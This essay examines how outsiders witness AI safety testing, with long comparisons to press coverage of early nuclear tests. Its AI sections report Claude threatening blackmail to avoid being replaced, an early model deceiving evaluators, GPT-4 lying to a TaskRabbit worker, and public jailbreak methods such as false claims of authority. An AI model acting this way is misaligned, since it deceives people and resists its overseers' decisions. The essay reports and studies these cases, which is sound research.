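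In an updated version of the May review, METR explained that the February report had no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on. But the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and monitoring, and METR had not reviewed whether leaving it out was appropriate. Counting redactions can therefore make a company look more open than it is, because evidence that was never in a report doesn't have to be redacted.

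The August 2026 risk report is the clearest case of a private version differing meaningfully from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

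The difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Calculating the 1.97 took some expertise, but an attentive lay witness could have noticed that Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private just by comparing the two documents.

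### How METR judges and reports redactions

METR's main test for a redaction is whether the missing information was important to its conclusions. If it was, METR tries to describe what is missing without revealing it. For its November work at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It puts this information in a summary at the top of each report. In the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, it also tries to point out where non-public evidence informed its view.

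This shows readers how much a redaction matters, but not whether the company had a good enough reason for it. The results can vary widely. In August, METR could assure readers that, beyond what it had noted, they were missing little of importance about the Hugging Face attack. In November, when it published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it had to tell them that most of the evidence it found most informative had been removed. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

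Anthropic said that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if AI is speeding up AI research, a detailed account of how could help other companies speed up too, and Anthropic's chief executive had been calling for the industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and Anthropic describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. An outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular cut, and the company may not always separate them either.

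### A published conclusion and the evidence behind it

METR's main conclusion in November was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, roughly those with a clear measure of success. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks.

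The table sets out what a reader of this conclusion can see and what they have to take on trust.

| Evidence | What the reader can see | What only METR saw | What the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | An estimate that scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Anthropic's internal benchmark data | That the data are complete and METR analysed them well |
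| Interviews | That METR held about fifteen | The conversations themselves | That METR heard from the right people and understood them |
| Records of computing power, staff numbers and AI use | That METR reviewed them, and whatever it could publish about them | The full records | That the missing figures do not undermine the conclusion |
| The most informative evidence | A minority of it, and descriptions of important redactions | All of it | That METR weighed it sensibly and described the gaps fairly |

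The published benchmark estimate of 1.9 is close to METR's overall figure of 2, so a reader who distrusted the hidden evidence could still reach a similar conclusion. But they would need to decide how much to rely on that estimate, because other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A reader would struggle to choose between these explanations without more data.

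METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain. Readers have to take this estimate more on trust than the acceleration itself. Benchmark scores can show that models are improving faster, but determining whether the reason is AI, more computing power or better staff requires evidence from inside the company.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with complete access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity. She argued that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on "opaque judgment", because it has no settled methods for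 measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. When a financial auditor approves accounts that nobody else has seen in full, readers at least know which rules the auditor applied.

People are drawing large conclusions from the part of the evidence that was published. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted the redactions but took METR's findings as a sign that time was running out. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. He noted that a naive extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away. He may be too alarmed if the redacted evidence suggests a bottleneck, and many of his readers may not be alarmed enough if it suggests the opposite.

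A lay witness could have confirmed that the interviews took place and that Anthropic handed over the records METR listed. With access to METR's draft, they could also have checked that the published version described each important cut. But they could not have judged whether the hidden evidence supported a doubling.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators depend on employees who are willing to explain things, and three such employees lost their jobs in the autumn of 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the allegation that they had shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Mikita Balesni had also worked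 on. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no specific reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

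Korbak's account is different. He says that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that the company had been making up its policies as the investigation went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they then stood. Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and believed senior colleagues supported the work.

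Wang's case seems to have had little to do with METR. She said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. This counts against the simplest explanation, that OpenAI fired all three for talking to METR.

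Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three have an interest in defending their conduct, and an employer may have good reasons not to discuss personnel matters in public. Still, Korbak's dismissal is worrying even if he broke a rule. OpenAI had given him the job of talking to investigators, and he says it never told him in writing what he had done wrong. His former colleagues therefore have little idea what to avoid.

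The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced terms that let Apollo speak freely only to employees the company had approved. The timing doesn't show that the firings led to these terms, and an approved list may even reassure the people on it, since they know they have permission. Korbak and colleagues had themselves asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. On October 31, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company.

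An employee who talks to an outside observer takes a much bigger risk than the observer does. METR kept its access to OpenAI, while its main contact there, Korbak, lost his job. Talking to a journalist or councillor would probably be even riskier, since employees would have less professional reason to confide in them and the public would be more likely to hear what was said. Written rules about what staff may tell a witness would help, though Korbak's official role did not protect him. Witnesses could also reduce the risk to staff by reporting what they saw happen, such as a refused request or a restarted test, rather than what someone told them. Even that may not protect staff if only three employees were in the room.

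## Journalists and members of the public at AI tests

Members of the public have occasionally helped to test AI models, and companies have occasionally invited reporters to learn how testing works. Few of these people were lay witnesses in the full sense, because the public mostly tried out systems that companies had already built, and reporters mostly heard about finished tests. Still, their experience gives some idea of what non-specialists notice at a test and how the press reports the results.

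### The public competition at DEF CON

In August 2023, people competed to make chatbots misbehave at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the competition. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a White House article (Mislove, 2023), called it the first public event of its kind. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, according to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The models came from companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers announced in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* that 220 community college students and others had taken part alongside the hackers.

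CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, a report from the event, describes a mixed crowd. Some people had decades of experience in software, and one was an 11-year-old who was delighted to get directions to a volcano that didn't exist. A company's own testers would probably not have thought to ask about William H. Murray, an important figure in Oklahoma's early history, but Carlos Moreno, who helps lead an arts nonprofit in Tulsa, did. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist segregation laws.

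Participants chose from 21 topics, submitted the conversations in which they thought a model had failed, and earned points if the judges agreed. The judges sometimes disagreed. One participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions. Some judges thought the model was only describing what the profession contributes to society, but Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence and helped with the judging, thought it was ranking people. The public knows about this dispute, which a table of scores would not have shown, because a reporter was there to ask.

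ITPro Today reported that judges accepted 76% of submissions on faulty maths, 61% on geographic misinformation and 45% on legal misinformation. These figures don't measure how often chatbots make mistakes, because people submitted only the conversations they believed showed a failure. They made 2,702 submissions from more than 17,000 conversations.

The organisers expected to publish a full report in February 2024, but it came out around the start of April, judging by *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). The organisers found that some of the most successful tricks looked much like ordinary use, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority. One participant claimed to be a historian with a PhD and kept insisting that the First Amendment included a "right to violence" until the model agreed. The organisers concluded that innocent users could accidentally mislead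 a chatbot in the same way.

Readers of the report could not learn which company's model had done worst. The companies had taken part only after the White House got involved, and the event hid the models' names from participants. The published conversations do not identify the developers either. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like". There was a technical reason not to rank the models, since some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied products with extra filters, but the anonymity must also have suited any company that had done badly. Employees of two of the companies, Cohere and Google, helped write the report, and every partner received a copy for review before publication, although the writers said they had worked independently.

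Participants could describe a failure in detail but could not ask the company responsible to explain it, so the event did more for public education than for accountability.

### What organisers and participants concluded

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) drew on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. They found that such events help people understand how AI fails, but restrict participants to judging finished systems when they might have wanted a say in how companies build AI. Participants had mixed feelings. Zuri, a community college student at DEF CON, liked the idea of more diverse people testing AI but suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data". One organiser, an AI governance expert whom the researchers call Samantha, instead thought that most people don't care how AI is designed and just want protection.

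Cattell sharply criticised his own event. He called it "misnamed" in a talk summarised by tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, because red teaming ought to involve an adversary. In DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, he argued that the public cannot red-team a model while companies fail to document properly what it is supposed to do. Without a clear specification, nobody can tell whether a strange answer is a fault, and the dispute over the doctors supports his argument.

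He tried to fix this at the next DEF CON, in August 2024. Participants examined a single model. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that they looked for flaws missing from its model card, a document describing what the model should do. Nearly 500 people took part, and the organisers paid $7,850 to 48 of them. The top earner had never heard of model evaluations before. This suggests that an outsider can quickly learn to do useful work, though people who attend a hacking conference are not typical members of the public.

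### Public exercises in 2025 and 2026

Later events were more specialised. Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI security, ran a month-long competition with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to do 44 forbidden things, such as handing over private data, and about 62,000 attempts worked. The prizes totalled $171,800. Gray Swan again kept the names of the 22 models secret during the event. In another Gray Swan competition, participants attacked 13 frontier models, and NIST, the US standards agency, helped to analyse the results.

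These competitions cover far more than DEF CON did, and a forbidden action is easier to recognise than an offensive remark. But the members of the public who enter them are more like freelance testers than witnesses, because they can vouch only for their own attempts and cannot see how the company responds to the results.

Singapore came closer to having witnesses at the 2026 challenge run by its agency IMDA. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. Participants succeeded if they obtained a secret piece of text, which made success easy to judge. In Khmer, one app revealed its secret as soon as someone asked whether it knew any special words. In English, getting the secret from the same app took 58 different techniques and more than an hour. Government observers attended,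 including staff from the French and South Korean AI safety institutes. However, they were officials with a professional interest in AI, and IMDA at first published only initial observations, planning to release the full findings later in the year.

### A vending machine in a newsroom

In mid-November 2025, Joanna Stern, a technology columnist at the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed to let Claude run a vending machine in the paper's newsroom. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) reports that Claude gave away a PlayStation, ordered a live fish and lost hundreds of dollars.

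Her colleagues helped the AI fail. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, accused it of breaking a clearly fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging. All the prices dropped to zero, according to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025). The experiment ended after three weeks.

Stern and her colleagues could read the prices, count the money and look at the fish without relying on Anthropic's word. But Anthropic had chosen what they would see. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) noted that the company lent them the machine, and Wilkins reported for the website Futurism that its red team had devised the test. Willison's *Project Vend* described a similar trial that Anthropic had already run in its own office with Andon Labs, an AI safety firm. FlowingData assumed that Anthropic had known what would happen.

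The trial also measured only how Claude performs in a room full of journalists eager to make it fail. The result is useful, and the failures were easy to show to the public because they were harmless and funny. Tests of whether a model can help with a biological weapon don't have these advantages. A company could invite reporters to trials like this one for years and still keep them out of the weapons tests.

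### Reporters inside Anthropic

Around the same time, Anderson Cooper visited Anthropic's headquarters for the television programme *60 Minutes* and interviewed Dario Amodei and members of the teams that test Claude and study its inner workings. The written version, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, describes what the teams do but not what conditions, if any, Anthropic set for the visit.

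The most dramatic part of the CBS News report concerned a test that Anthropic had already run. Claude, acting as an assistant at a fake company, learned from emails that it was about to be shut down and that Kyle, the one employee who could prevent this, was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown within five minutes. The researcher Joshua Batson said his team had found activity inside the model that they identified as panic. CBS News also told its audience that Claude has no thoughts or feelings, but did not explain how both statements could be true.

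Anthropic said it had since made changes and Claude no longer attempted blackmail when retested. A reporter watching the second test could have confirmed this for the runs they saw, but could not have told whether Claude had become safer in general or had only learned to behave well in this scenario. The reporter could have asked whether the researchers had tried a different scenario.

The most important moments in testing may happen when no visitors are present. Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which retells an investigation by *TIME* magazine, describes how five members of Anthropic's red team were at a conference in February 2025 when they learned that a trial had indicated that a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could help terrorists make biological weapons. They ran back to their hotel, turned a bed on its side to use as a desk and studied the data for hours. They still weren't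 sure that the model was safe, and Anthropic delayed the release by 10 days.

*TIME* presumably pieced this together afterwards from interviews. A witness in the test room would have missed it. The story also flatters Anthropic, since it shows staff taking a danger seriously and the company accepting a delay. Readers cannot know whether there were other worrying results that nobody mentioned to a journalist.

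### How the blackmail test became a headline

Anthropic had first made the blackmail story public in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. In the original version, the emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

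The researchers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. It often threatened to reveal the affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values, and even more often when they implied that the new system had different values. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with the people in charge.

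Anthropic also wrote that extreme actions like this were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model. This is consistent with the 84% figure because blackmail was rare across the situations Anthropic tested but common in this one, which the researchers had built to produce it. Two journalists in a hurry could each have quoted one of these statements accurately and left their readers with opposite impressions.

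Many outlets chose the alarming version. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* said that the model could blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it" before explaining the set-up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84% figure in its headline without the scenario. Someone who read only that headline could reasonably think Claude usually resorts to blackmail when a user annoys it.

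The same headline also referred to a finding by Apollo Research that the model deceived people strategically more than any other model Apollo had studied. Apollo had tested an early snapshot and advised against releasing it. Anthropic thought the snapshot behaved this way largely because it was too willing to follow harmful instructions, which further training had mostly fixed. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Apollo had tested an early version. But it also said the model tried less drastic measures before blackmailing the engineer, which is hard to reconcile with a test that left it no other way to avoid replacement.

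Other coverage was more careful. Fortune (2025) called the test fictional in its summary and explained further down that the researchers had denied the model ethical options. Nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone, and it could always have accepted being replaced, but readers who learned about the denied options could make the opposite mistake and dismiss the result as a trick.

A reporter at the test could have read the emails and watched the threats appear. More usefully, they could have asked how many scenarios the researchers had tried before finding one that produced blackmail so reliably. But attending would not have prevented the worst headlines, because the facts they omitted were already in the system card, a few lines from the 84% figure. Journalists had the document, and they or their editors left those facts out.

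### Whether bad coverage discourages openness

After Anthropic chose to publish its test results, people on social media said the results made them distrust the company. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that this reaction would lead other companies to disclose less. She pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late.

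Both of those examples came before the blackmail headlines, so the headlines can't have caused them. The headlines don't seem to have deterred Anthropic either. As Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment*, the company went on to test 16 models from various developers and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own. It later retold the story on national television. Amodei may not mind alarming results. Goldman's worry is more convincing for a company that would prefer to reassure people, and such a company would probably also be reluctant to let a reporter watch.

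### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, described how outside testers from the group that later became METR had checked whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one exercise, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

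Headlines reported that GPT-4 had hired a human and lied to them. The model did lie, but it had much more help than most readers would have guessed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through a fuller account of the exercise that June and pointed out that a tester had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model, which could not browse on its own. The testers had also concluded that the versions they tried were ineffective at copying themselves or acquiring resources without help.

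A lay witness would have made a real difference here, because anyone can see that a person is doing the typing, and OpenAI's short description did not make this clear. A reporter who had been there could have written a less exciting but more accurate story, in which GPT-4 lied when a worker questioned it and a human had set up the conversation. For the blackmail test, by contrast, the company that ran it had already published the details that a reporter would have been best placed to observe.

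### What alarming accounts do to readers

There seems to be little research on how accurately journalists cover AI evaluations, but there is some on how readers react to writing about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read excerpts from published texts. The 97 who read articles about severe risks from AI came away with a more negative view of its effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe.

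The second finding is less certain than the first. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the change in questions may have caused some of the fall.

The other participants read neutral explanations of AI, some of which used human terms such as "think" to describe what models do. The wording made little difference to their opinions. Hou and colleagues suggest that people may respond more to a text's substance than to its style. If so, Fox Business' line about a fearless AI may have mattered less than whether readers learned how the test worked. However, the experiment took place in a single sitting and did not compare different ways of reporting the same alarming result.

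Lay witnesses might not raise public trust in AI safety testing. A witness who gave a fair and complete account of the blackmail test might well leave people less confident in the testing than before, even if the researchers had done their work properly.

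## Reporters and official observers at early nuclear weapons tests

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and within a year was inviting large numbers of reporters to watch tests. At several of the early tests, reporters could honestly describe what they saw and still leave the public too confident.

### The reporter at Trinity

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. In the spring of 1945, he asked the *New York Times* to lend him its science reporter, William Laurence. The Army wanted a civilian to help draft press releases and news stories and to explain the project to the public, according to The Conversation's *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb*. Laurence had won a Pulitzer Prize for his science writing, and his keen support for atomic power in the 1930s had earned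 him the nickname "Atomic Bill", according to WNYC Studios' *Keeping Secrets*.

In return for the story, William L. Laurence had to get Groves's approval for every word he sent out, HistoryNet reports. The Manhattan Project also paid him on top of his *Times* salary, according to History News Network, which cites research by his biographer Vincent Kiernan.

On July 16, 1945, Laurence watched the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, from about 20 miles away (Los Alamos Historical Society, *A Journalist at Trinity and Over Nagasaki*). He was the only journalist there, and he also wrote a series of press releases for the government to send out afterwards, so he was helping to write the official account that a journalist might have been expected to check. In September, the *Times* printed his eyewitness report of the bombing of Nagasaki with a note that called him a special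 consultant to the project but did not mention the extra pay or Groves's veto (reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *William Leonard Laurence*).

That same month, the Army took a group of reporters to the Trinity site to answer accounts from Japan of radiation sickness. *When New York Times Reporter Was Chief Propagandist for Atomic Bomb* (2020) describes how Laurence repeatedly dismissed the Japanese claims as "propaganda" in his report. He was the only reporter who knew about a scare after the test, when scientists in jeeps chased a radioactive cloud and their Geiger counters went off the scale. The *Times* said in an editorial that the tour had "an oddly reassuring effect".

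The tour could not have settled the question, because it could only show reporters whether the site was safe to visit eight weeks after the explosion, and people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been there when the bombs went off. Laurence was the only reporter on the tour who knew to ask about the cloud, but he had agreed to let Groves decide what he published, and he seems to have had little wish to alarm anyone.

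### Who went to Bikini

In July 1946, a joint Army and Navy task force under Vice Admiral William Blandy exploded two atomic bombs among a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The tests, called Operation Crossroads, were meant to find out what the bomb would do to a navy. Groves wanted the reporters "locked up on the press ship" and sent home after they had written what they could see. The Navy wanted the tests treated as the story of the year, and *Time* reported that the Navy won.

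The Navy had a reason to welcome witnesses. Politicians were debating whether to merge it with the Army, and some people in Washington suspected that it would rig the tests, presumably to make its ships look tougher than they were. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Crossroads* quotes the official aim of letting reporters see enough to "satisfy the public as to the fairness and general results". A company that admitted lay witnesses to an AI evaluation would probably state a similar aim.

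*Time* counted 169 journalists. Mitchel (1946), in *Operation Crossroads*, an account by a member of the task force's press staff, counted more than 160. Most lived and worked on the *Appalachian*, a command ship with radio equipment for sending their stories. Mitchel put 118 of them there, while the Navy's historians say 131. About 30 more were at Kwajalein, the atoll from which the bomber took off.

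The organisers set quotas that gave the British press three places, the same number as Chicago's, and the Soviet Union and nine other countries one each. They turned down *Vogue*, Superman Enterprises and a dozen comic-book publishers, but accepted *Charm*, a fashion magazine, and *Air Aces*, a pulp comic. They investigated every correspondent and had each one sign away the rights to any invention inspired by watching the bomb.

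The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission also sent observers, who travelled on a separate ship. Two of them were from the Soviet Union. One of the two, Simon Alexandrov, was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project. He told an American scientist that the test was meant "to frighten the Soviets" but that they were "not afraid", according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

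Bikini's inhabitants had the most at stake, but the Navy had moved them to another atoll in March. *Bikini Overture*, a chapter of the official public report, mentions in a footnote that only their magistrate, Juda, saw a test and that the other 161 heard about it second-hand. Juda arrived the day before the second shot, when Washington had not yet approved his visit, and officers on the flagship received him "amid much embarrassment".

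Mitchel says nobody censored the reporters' copy, though officials reviewed all photographs before release. The reporters learned nothing about the design of the bomb. At one press conference, the technical director introduced a bomb expert as a man who would tell them almost anything "except what you want to know".

These arrangements gave the reporters a fair chance of noticing a crude attempt to cheat. But reporters could not tell by watching an explosion whether the Federation of American Scientists (1946) was right to object, as it had in May, that the tests were purely military and that scientists expected to learn nothing of scientific value from them.

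### What the reporters could see

In the first test, Able, a plane dropped a bomb that exploded above the lagoon on July 1. Reporters watched from the *Appalachian*, at least 18 miles away. Mitchel wrote that they could do little more than describe the cloud and list the ships that the task force's own planes reported sunk. Eight hours later they were anchored six or seven miles from the target, where they could make out silhouettes and a few fires.

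Some of the more experienced correspondents told their editors it was too early to know what had happened. Others, in a hurry to be first, reported that the bomb was "not so much", a phrase attributed to a Russian observer. Within a day they toured the target fleet and saw ships still afloat but with wrecked superstructures. Much of the crew on those ships would have died. According to Mitchel, many correspondents stuck to their first story anyway.

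Two radio correspondents at Kwajalein, 240 miles from the explosion, falsely reported that the bomb had gone off three seconds early and about a mile and a half too high, and the story made headlines across the country. Joint Task Force One's *Technical Report of Operation Crossroads* (1946) recorded that the bomb had actually missed its intended point by 710 yards, for reasons the task force could not explain.

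An Associated Press story in the *Evening Star* (1946) reported that by July 3 the Navy was saying the bomb had damaged or sunk 59 of 73 target ships. But five days later the *Pittsburgh Press* (1946) portrayed the submarine *Skate* as defying the bomb, because it could still sail under its own power despite looking like a wreck.

Expectations were partly to blame. Blandy had explained beforehand that he had spread the ships out to get every degree of damage, from severe to negligible, rather than to sink as many as possible. Hanson Baldwin of the *New York Times* complained that some of his colleagues had nevertheless built the bomb up so much that a let-down was inevitable. He also thought too many people had gone along "for the ride".

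About half as many correspondents covered the second shot, Baker, on July 25, although naval experts considered it more important. Mitchel thought the correspondents' reports were mostly accurate. But the public had lost interest by then, and the live radio broadcast drew a small audience.

### Danger that had to be measured

The two bombs released almost the same amount of energy. The figures below come from Joint Task Force One, except for the numbers of correspondents, which come from Mitchel.

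| | Able, July 1 | Baker, July 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the bomb | 518 feet above the lagoon | 90 feet under water |
| Energy, in kilotons of TNT | 19.1 | 20.3 |
| Ships sunk or capsized | 5 | 9 |
| Correspondents | More than 160 | About half as many |
| Where the radioactive debris went | Up and away with the cloud | 10–50% stayed in the water and on the ships |
| How long the ships stayed contaminated | Usually less than a day | Weeks or months |

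After Able, the rising cloud carried most of the radioactive material away. Baker threw about two million tons of water into the air. As it fell back, a bank of radioactive mist spread across the lagoon at 45 miles an hour and covered most of the fleet. All but nine of the target ships were highly contaminated. On most of the contaminated ships, anyone on deck would have received a lethal dose within one to seven minutes.

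Many of these ships were still floating but were too contaminated for a navy to use, though someone watching from a distance might well have thought they had survived. The task force called the contamination a "lingering and invisible menace". At first, washing the decks cut the radioactivity to between a half and a fifth of its original level, but further washing achieved less. Plutonium, which can kill in tiny amounts if inhaled or swallowed, made the ships dangerous to board for months.

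Deaths from radiation also took time to appear. On July 16, Blandy announced that Able had killed 15.3% of the 3,519 test animals so far and that he expected more to die over the next three months. The *Evening Star*'s *Excessive deaths of Bikini animals denied by Blandy* (1946) contrasted his announcement with an officer's remark the day before that the animals were dying like flies. Most of the animals in the Baker test were dead by November, long after the correspondents had gone home, although all of the animals had been inside the ships.

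The task force's technical report was top secret and not fully declassified until 1982, but officials did not hide the contamination entirely. Mitchel wrote in October 1946 about the "extensive radioactivity" on the ships, and the official public report said that Bikini was not yet safe for its inhabitants to return. The public could have learned about the contamination, but it was a less exciting story than the explosion.

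David Bradley, a doctor who worked at Bikini as a radiation monitor, did more than most to explain the radioactivity there. He watched the Able test from a plane 20 miles away, according to *Time*'s review of his book, *No Place to Hide*. Rauner Library's *Operation Crossroads* (2012) quotes his log for that day, which says that he and his companions "saw no flash through our goggles, and felt no impact". He was no better placed than the reporters to observe the explosion, and he learned what he knew by measuring radioactivity over the following weeks.

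In the review *No Place to Hide*, Klein, an aeronautics professor who had also served at Bikini, described Bradley as a typical member of the radiation safety team. Many people there must have known roughly what Bradley knew, but he was unusual in publishing it for a general audience. In 1947 he wrote to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear programme, that Americans could not afford "the luxury of ignorance".

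### What the public thought

Social scientists used the Bikini tests to study public opinion. A committee under the sociologist Leonard Cottrell planned nationwide surveys for June and August 1946, before and after the tests. Researchers used ordinary polling and longer interviews. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reports the results of both. Eberhart (1947) summarised the interviews for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

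Many people were surprised that the bombs had not sunk more ships, but Eberhart concluded that the tests had not changed the general belief that the atomic bomb was in a class of its own. She describes this only in broad terms, so it is hard to say whether the tests changed opinion slightly or not at all.

Interviewers asked people how worried they were about the bomb. Half said they were not worried at all, and a quarter admitted to being worried. The reasons people gave for not worrying suggest that Bikini had not reassured them. Only one in seven of the unworried said that the bomb was no threat to Americans, and only about 1% of people in the survey said that its danger had been exaggerated. More often, the unworried said that they couldn't do anything about it, that they were too busy, or that it was the government's job. One person knew that the bomb could destroy whole cities but said,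 "I let the government worry about it."

People were in awe of the bomb but knew little about the issues it raised. A third could not say what the United Nations was for, even though the main proposal for controlling the bomb was to hand it to the UN. Well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence against the bomb before other countries could build bombs, and only a quarter said no defence existed.

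Eberhart also asked where people had learned about the bomb. A third remembered seeing it on film. They tended to say films had given them the best idea of how destructive it was, but few had got most of their information that way. Her article reports no question about radioactivity, so it cannot show whether people had understood the most important result of the second test.

### Live from Nevada

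The government began testing bombs in the Nevada desert in 1951 and at first kept reporters out, although the explosions lit up the sky and shook Las Vegas. *Live From Nevada, It's an A-Bomb Test* describes how public curiosity grew until, on April 22, 1952, television showed a nuclear test live to the whole country for the first time.

About 200 reporters, including the broadcaster Walter Cronkite, watched from a hill they named News Nob, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023). They were about nine miles from the explosion. *Battlefield of the Cold War*, the Department of Energy's official history (Fehner and Gosling, 2006), quotes a reporter who compared the shock wave to the sound of a revolver fired at close range. An estimated 35 million people watched on television. Viewers in Los Angeles got a good picture, but many elsewhere saw shifting geometrical patterns and what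 looked like confetti.

Fehner and Gosling think the American people still came away with a clearer idea of the tests' importance. That seems doubtful for the viewers who saw confetti. Even the scientists at the test could not measure the explosion by looking at it. One of them, Alvin Graves, told reporters that the bomb was "definitely more powerful" than those used at Nagasaki and Bikini, but that he did not yet know its exact yield (Las Vegas Sun, 1952).

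The Federal Civil Defense Administration used later broadcast tests to learn how ordinary homes would stand up to a nuclear attack and to persuade the public to prepare for one. For a test in March 1953, it built houses near the blast site, filled them with furniture and mannequins, and invited more than 600 civil defence observers and journalists, according to the Department of Energy. The National Security Archive notes that the broadcast suggested people could survive an atomic bomb if they had a good shelter. Within a few years, much larger bombs had made survival far less likely.

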